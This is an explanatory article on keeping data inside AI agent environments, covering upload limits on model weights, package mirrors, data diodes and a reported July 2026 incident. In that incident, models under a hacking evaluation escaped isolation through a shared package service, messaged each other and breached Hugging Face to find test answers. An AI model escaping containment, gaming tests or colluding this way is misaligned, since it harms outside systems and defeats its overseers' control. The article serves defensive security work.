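8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A 256-bit encryption key takes

256 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000256 seconds, or about a quarter of a millisecond.

Here are the same two secrets with two of middling size, at that speed and at one a thousand times slower:

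| Secret | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 1 kilobit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.26 milliseconds | 0.26 seconds |
| One page of control logic | 3,000 characters | 0.024 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Network diagram | 2 megabytes | 16 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 93 days | 254 years |

A rate limit on the link protects secrets that are very large and of little use in small pieces, such as the weights. It doesn't protect a key, because two pages of text take up as much space as 187 keys, so any limit that lets the manufacturer's report through would also let a key through.

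A limit on output size can prevent the theft of a whole database, but small, valuable pieces can still leave. Suppose a hospital holds 10 terabytes of patient records and lets an agent send out 1 megabyte of results a day. At that rate, less than 0.004% of the data could leave in a year. But if one patient's record takes up 50 kilobytes, the records of 20 patients could leave each day. Protecting individual patients therefore still depends on checking the content of the outputs.

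Small secrets are safer if the agent never receives them. A separate program can log in or sign a file on the agent's behalf, so the agent doesn't need the password or key. The company could also leave the network diagram out of the folder for the bearing report, since the report doesn't need it.

### Limits around model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made an early public case for limiting how fast data can leave the servers. He argued that weights, unlike most secrets, are very large files, so with a low enough limit, even an attacker who had completely taken over the servers couldn't get the weights out.

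In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, describes five levels of security. The top three include limits on outgoing data:

| Level and attacker | Suggested limit | For a 1-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|
| 3: criminal groups and insiders | Less than 1% of the weights' size a year, as one option for staff who run their own code on the weights | 10 gigabytes a year |
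| 4: most operations by leading state groups | For example, 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits a second |
| 5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network, including anything people carry out | 600 gigabytes a year |

The limit for level 5 would let more than half of a model this size leave in a year, which looks loose on its own. But several people also have to approve anything that leaves, and each disc or drive can hold at most a hundredth of the weights.

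A thief also may not need the full file. Weights at lower precision take less space and still work fairly well, and part of a model might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the file size, which would cut the 93 days in the example to about nine. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also raises concerns about compression, and calls strict upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences.

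RAND's experts disagreed sharply about rate limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both views are plausible for a popular service. If a model sends a million replies an hour, each 2,000 characters long, it outputs a terabyte in about 21 days, so no limit that permits this traffic could rule out the theft of a terabyte within a month. But to steal data that fast, a thief would have to replace every real reply with stolen data, and users would notice at once. A limit on a busy service therefore mainly forces a thief to be slow or conspicuous, and someone has to watch for signs of theft.

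When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules in May 2025, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit the data leaving the systems that hold model weights. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. Anthropic expected eventually to make the limits low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. As part of this work, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Its other defences included two-party authorisation and controls on software.

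Stricter versions are still at the planning stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping weights in enclaves whose outgoing bandwidth is physically limited. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted media. It is a first draft, aimed at readiness by 2028 or 2029, and it acknowledges that the bandwidth limit could make training one model across several sites infeasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings that run trained models behind data diodes and strict internal partitions. RAND considers such buildings possible with proven technology, but recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next steps.

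A small leak may be acceptable if the secret is large enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that tolerating a few kilobits a second makes defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But a server that answers users can never prevent leaks entirely. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, estimate how likely each small piece of a reply is to have come from the claimed model, and use this to calculate the most data a capable attacker could smuggle out in ordinary replies. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, conclude that leaks too slow to move a whole model can still carry small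 secrets.

An AI company's research methods are among those small secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Its main remedy is to divide the knowledge so that no person or system has all of it. RAND's earlier report warned that rate limits might also stop protecting model weights if much smaller models became dangerous.

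### Files that act after release

Some outputs can run code or open outside connections. The agent might add a script that draws the vibration charts, a spreadsheet with a macro, or a link to further data. When someone at the manufacturer opens the link, their computer contacts an outside server, and the plant's guard can't see that traffic. The guard should remove links, or allow only those to addresses on a short list.

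A configuration file can do harm without containing any secret. If the agent writes the settings for the plant's export program, one changed line could add a column to every future export. The operator would approve the file because it looks harmless, and the data would later leave through a trusted route. An agent should therefore never write the settings of the guard or the export program that handles its files.

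For code that someone on the receiving side will run, several precautions are available, and each can establish something different:

| Precaution | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Review | What the code appears to do | Whether the reviewer missed something |
| Testing in isolation | What the code did in those tests | What it will do with other data, on another machine or at a later date |
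| Signature | That this is the file that passed the tests | Whether the tests were good enough |
| Few privileges | What the code can't reach, whatever it contains | Whether it uses its permitted access correctly |

Restricted privileges give the strongest protection because they don't depend on anyone understanding the code. If the chart script can only read one folder and write one image, with no network access, a hidden fault in it can spoil the chart but can't send anything out. But the manufacturer has to set those restrictions, and the water company can't check that it has, so sending an image of the chart is safer than sending the script.

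Thiergart and colleagues combine several of these precautions. Only tested and signed code may run inside the enclaves that hold the weights, and experiments that AI models conduct run outside them, in confined environments. RAND wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code. At level 4, it adds a wait of at least 24 hours for code that controls access to the weights, so that an attacker who has compromised several employees' computers can't propose and approve a change overnight. A wait would also help with changes that agents write, but only if someone reviews the changes during that time.

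### Moving the agent to the data

The bearing agent works inside the plant so the records never have to leave. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What agents look like when the data can't leave the building* (2026), Gil Peleg recommends a partial version of this for banks and insurers. The model stays in the cloud and receives only the task, a list of tools and a description of how the data is organised. Software inside the company reads the records and returns only results that the person making the request is entitled to see.

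Peleg wants the most sensitive part of this software to be small and dull, with a fixed list of operations and no way to run code from outside. Reading live records also avoids decisions based on an old copy. But the company has to accept delays and limit the agent's queries so they don't overload a working system. At the plant, the agent could read a copy of the historian that also stays inside.

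It makes a great difference whether the model moves in too:

| Transfer | Agent and model outside | Tools inside, model outside | Agent and model inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source records | Leave in an export | Stay inside | Stay inside |
| Results that the model reads | Already outside | Leave at every step | Stay inside |
| Finished work for outsiders | Already outside | Already outside | Leaves once, through the guard |
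| Updates | Stay outside the protected system | New tools enter | New models and tools enter |

When the model runs outside, many small exports replace the single daily one. An agent that makes 200 queries for a report sends out 200 results, and no operator will read them all. Results that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. If the model moves inside as well, only the report leaves, so a person can read it and the company can set a very low rate limit.

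Bringing the model into the plant creates a new problem if its weights are secret, because the plant then holds the model owner's weights while protecting its own records from that owner. Anthropic, writing about confidential computing, distinguishes the owner of the model, the owner of the data and the provider of the service. Confidential computing runs the model in protected hardware that can prove which software it is running, so the plant and the model's owner need to trust each other less. A model with freely downloadable weights avoids the problem because its weights aren't secret.

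Updates then become the main inbound transfer. A new version of a model is a large file of numbers that nobody can read, so the plant can check who signed it and how it performs in tests, but not what it will do in every situation. *ModeLeak*, from Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, describes how a poisoned model from a public collection could expose a company's other private models once someone deployed it. The plant should test each new model on a separate machine with invented records, and run it with no more access than the old one had.

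Moving the agent inside would be a poor choice for the pump schedule, because the export is a few columns of harmless readings and the move would put a program that reads contractors' notes on the same side of the boundary as the controllers. The bearing report is a better candidate, because it needs records that can't leave and produces two pages a month. A hospital has an even stronger reason to bring the agent inside if it would otherwise have to export whole patient records.

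RAND's proposed data centres run fixed software, which is one reason RAND recommends them only for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The water company could do something similar by updating its bearing agent once a year. It would be using an older model, but it would have only one new model to test each year.

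## Why do package mirrors and other shared services count as transfer points?

An isolated agent needs other software as well as an occasional new model. To draw vibration charts for the bearing report, the water company's agent might need a charting package, which is ready-made software that other programs can use. Programmers usually install packages from public collections called registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. The isolated machine can't reach those, so the company could run a package mirror inside the plant. A package mirror is a server that keeps copies of packages for other machines to install. A web cache similarly keeps copies of web pages.

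OpenAI gave its isolated agents a mirror for similar reasons, according to its technical report of 26 August 2026. The agents needed a working computer where they could install packages. The mirror let them do this without contacting public registries and made installation more reliable. Some tasks also had a web cache, with central controls on what it could fetch.

A mirror is a staging area in effect, because files wait on it between the outside world and the machines that use them. But it often has no guard or operator, and many workloads (separate running tasks) can reach it. Suppose 500 isolated workloads share one mirror and each can leave a file there. The mirror then connects

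500 × 499 ÷ 2 = 124,750 pairs of workloads,

although a network diagram would show no link between any two of them.

Many mirrors also connect to the internet to fetch packages, so an agent that can use such a mirror has indirect internet access. How much the agent can do with that access depends on the mirror's rules and any flaws in its software.

### Four choices that decide the risk

| Choice | Safer | Riskier | What can go wrong |
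|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Agents can only download | Agents can also upload | An agent leaves a file for others or replaces one they trust |
| Sharing | A separate copy for each task, deleted afterwards | One service for every task | One compromised mirror affects all the tasks |
| Filling | Staff load an approved list in advance | The mirror fetches whatever an agent requests | An agent's request causes traffic to the internet |
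| Credentials | Each task has its own, for downloads only | All tasks use the same one | Logs can't show which agent did what, and staff can't cut off one agent alone |

These choices affect one another. For example, a mirror that fetches on demand is never fully read-only, because each new request can add a file. The mirror's credentials also matter, because an agent that takes control of the mirror can use them.

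The water company can easily make the safer choice in every row, because one agent draws the same few charts each month. The safer choices are harder for an AI developer that runs thousands of different tasks, because someone has to predict which packages each task will need, and separate copies take up more storage.

### Poisoned packages

A poisoned package can harm any machine that installs it, and a mirror can deliver the same package to hundreds of machines. OpenAI describes a 2026 case in which one of its agents replaced a trusted container image (a program bundled with the files it needs to run) in the company's mirror. Any workload that later requested that image could have received and run the agent's version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did.

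Checking packages as they enter the mirror would not have prevented this, because the agent swapped the image inside the mirror. A list of expected hashes would let each machine refuse the swapped image, as long as the agents couldn't change the list.

Poisoned packages can also come from a public registry, as new releases of software that people already trust. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research showing that most projects' version rules accept compatible new releases automatically, so a malicious release can spread quickly. In 2025 and 2026, several package tools, including npm and GitHub's update tool Dependabot, therefore added "cooldowns", which hold back new releases for a set time. Renovate had offered a similar delay since 2019 because developers could withdraw an npm package within 72 hours of release,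 which could break any project that had already adopted it.

A mirror can delay new packages for every workload at once. The security newsletter tl;dr sec describes Package Proxy, an open-source tool by Jacob Torrey of Thinkst Canary that checks requests on their way to a registry. By default, it blocks any package less than 10 days old, to give people time to discover hidden malicious code.

Suppose 300 tasks a day install the latest version of a package, and a new release turns out to be malicious:

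| Researchers discover the problem after | Affected tasks without a delay | Affected tasks with a 10-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 600 | 0 |
| 12 days | 3,600 | 600 |
| 100 days | 30,000 | 27,000 |

The delay works very well against malicious code that people find quickly, but does little against code that stays hidden for months. It also relies on somebody examining the release during those 10 days. If everyone waited, people might take longer to find malicious code.

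The delay also holds back security fixes, and the Dependabot study cites research that links outdated packages to greater security risk. Even on an isolated machine that outsiders can't reach, an agent already there could exploit an unfixed flaw. Staff therefore need a way to check an urgent fix and release it early.

### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, models under evaluation at OpenAI got past their isolation through a shared package service and reached Hugging Face's systems. The models were taking a test of their hacking skills, with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and were looking for the answers. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that their only network access was for installing packages through this service. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the service itself had internet access so it could fetch packages.

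| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents on the package service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Responders trace an alert to the evaluation, but on-call staff advise that it doesn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover that someone has taken control of the service, and they shut it down |
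| 7 July | Evaluations resume with a rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its part in the incident |

The alert that led to the discovery came about eight weeks after the late-May observations. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response, and reports that the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They removed the agents' shared credential and restricted which requests the service would accept. But the rebuilt service could still reach the internet and still served many workloads, the same arrangement that had already failed.

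Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first denied all outbound network access to workloads in the affected research environment. It blocked their access to the package service and later removed the service from that environment. The longer-term design, reported on 26 August, assumes that an agent may take control of any single workload, service or machine.

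Before the incident, a workload could count as isolated if it had no internet connection of its own. Under the new rules, technical controls must also stop high-risk and untrusted workloads from reaching the internet through another system. These workloads may use only a cached internet service, and only if their tasks need it. Other research workloads can also use this service, and can have it fetch live pages, but only after case-by-case approval.

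To apply this rule, engineers have to trace every route. At the water plant, they could list everything the bearing agent can reach, then everything those systems can reach, and continue until the list stops growing. If the agent can reach the mirror, the mirror can reach an update server, and the update server can reach the internet, the agent has indirect internet access. Engineers trace cascaded connections in a cross-domain solution the same way.

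The network controls form two independent layers, one around each sandbox and one around the whole cluster of machines. An agent that takes over the machine running its sandbox might be able to turn off the sandbox's controls, but the cluster's controls should still block it. OpenAI also added measures to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries. The layers are independent only if no single account can change both.

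*OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how OpenAI tested this arrangement in an isolated copy of its research systems. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent already controlled the host machine and checked whether the outer network would still stop it. This tests the outer layer better than waiting for an agent to get through the inner one.

OpenAI is making the services that workloads can still reach safer by isolating, restricting or replacing them. For a package mirror, this could mean removing its route to other systems, allowing only downloads, or switching to simpler software. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, the permissions that accounts hold even when they aren't using them.

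OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI made it after the breach, when it already knew what to look for.

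To make the changes, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer.

The mirror was only one of several possible routes out. On 20 September, a research agent reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the controls on another supporting service. 林 reports that the training job continued for about two and a half hours after staff began looking into the alarm. OpenAI paused training again, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, describes the earlier upgrades as insufficient.

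Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published later that month, describes an "offline world" for its models. All reinforcement learning for its most advanced models now uses stored web pages, according to 林, and the live internet is off limits to agents in training and in most evaluations. OpenAI says it can't disconnect the infrastructure completely because it still needs outside connections to run and monitor experiments. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July but didn't assess the later improvements, so the evidence that the new design works comes mainly from OpenAI.

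### Would a data diode have stopped the incident?

In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, Dutta, who works for the diode vendor OPSWAT, claims that a design built around diodes "would have blocked it at every stage". In this design, the agents work in a closed environment with its own package registry. Approved software enters through an inward diode, and the agents have no route to the internet.

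The claim can be tested by asking what would happen to each flow of data if an inward diode were the environment's only link to the outside:

| Flow | Did the work need it? | With the diode |
|---|---|---|
| Packages and test tasks coming in | Yes | Continues |
| The mirror's requests to public registries | Only to fetch packages on demand | Stops |
| Live web pages | Not for this test, though some other workloads needed browsing | Stops, but stored pages can still enter |
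| Agents' traffic to Hugging Face | No | Stops |
| Messages between agents through the mirror | No | Continues |
| Scores and logs going out to researchers | Yes | Stops, so they need another route |

Dutta is right about the most serious harm. The agents needed two-way communication to break into Hugging Face, and the diode would have prevented that communication even if they had taken complete control of the mirror. Disconnecting the mirror from the internet would also have closed this route. The diode's advantage is that a software flaw or a configuration mistake can't reopen the route.

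"At every stage" is an exaggeration, though. The agents exchanged messages and took control of the package service and later a research cluster, all inside OpenAI's systems. A diode at the outer edge would have stopped these steps only if they depended on help from outside. Dutta also suggests keeping the test answers behind a diode, but the agents obtained answers from Hugging Face's servers, which a diode at OpenAI would not have protected.

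The scores and logs also have to leave the environment. A second diode could carry them, but a pair of diodes can create a two-way path, so the logs would have to go to a system that only stores them. Staff would also need another way to stop a run. A diode would be hard to fit around the existing environment because parts of it ran on rented cloud services, where customers usually can't install their own fibre. A small, separate site for the riskiest tests seems more practical.

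### Would a preloaded, read-only mirror have been enough?

Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI says some workloads needed packages. Both could be right, because an agent can need packages without needing a mirror that fetches them from the internet.

The hacking test had a fixed set of 898 tasks, so staff could have worked out in advance which packages the tasks needed, loaded them onto a mirror with no internet connection, and given each task its own read-only copy. This would probably have met the test's needs, and it would have stopped agents from using the package service to reach the internet or each other. It would not have closed routes through other services, as the September escape showed.

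The main difficulty is that staff will sometimes leave out something an agent needs. The test is meant to measure the most a model can do, so a missing tool could make the model look less capable than it is. A missing file can also lead to worse behaviour. In May, agents first misused the package service while working on tasks that depended on files they couldn't get. In July, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 that no model had solved, which made up only 22% of the test.

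A preloaded mirror should therefore return a clear error when a package isn't available, and the task should let the agent report the problem and stop. OpenAI is training its models to respond this way when a task is broken or impossible. Staff can review the missing packages and add suitable ones before the next run.

Preloading works less well for a software company whose coding agents often need packages released in the past week. That company could keep a mirror outside the protected system to fetch packages, apply a delay there, and copy approved packages to a read-only mirror inside. The water company doesn't need this extra step because it can load the charting package during the bearing agent's yearly update, check the hash, and leave the mirror unchanged until the next update.
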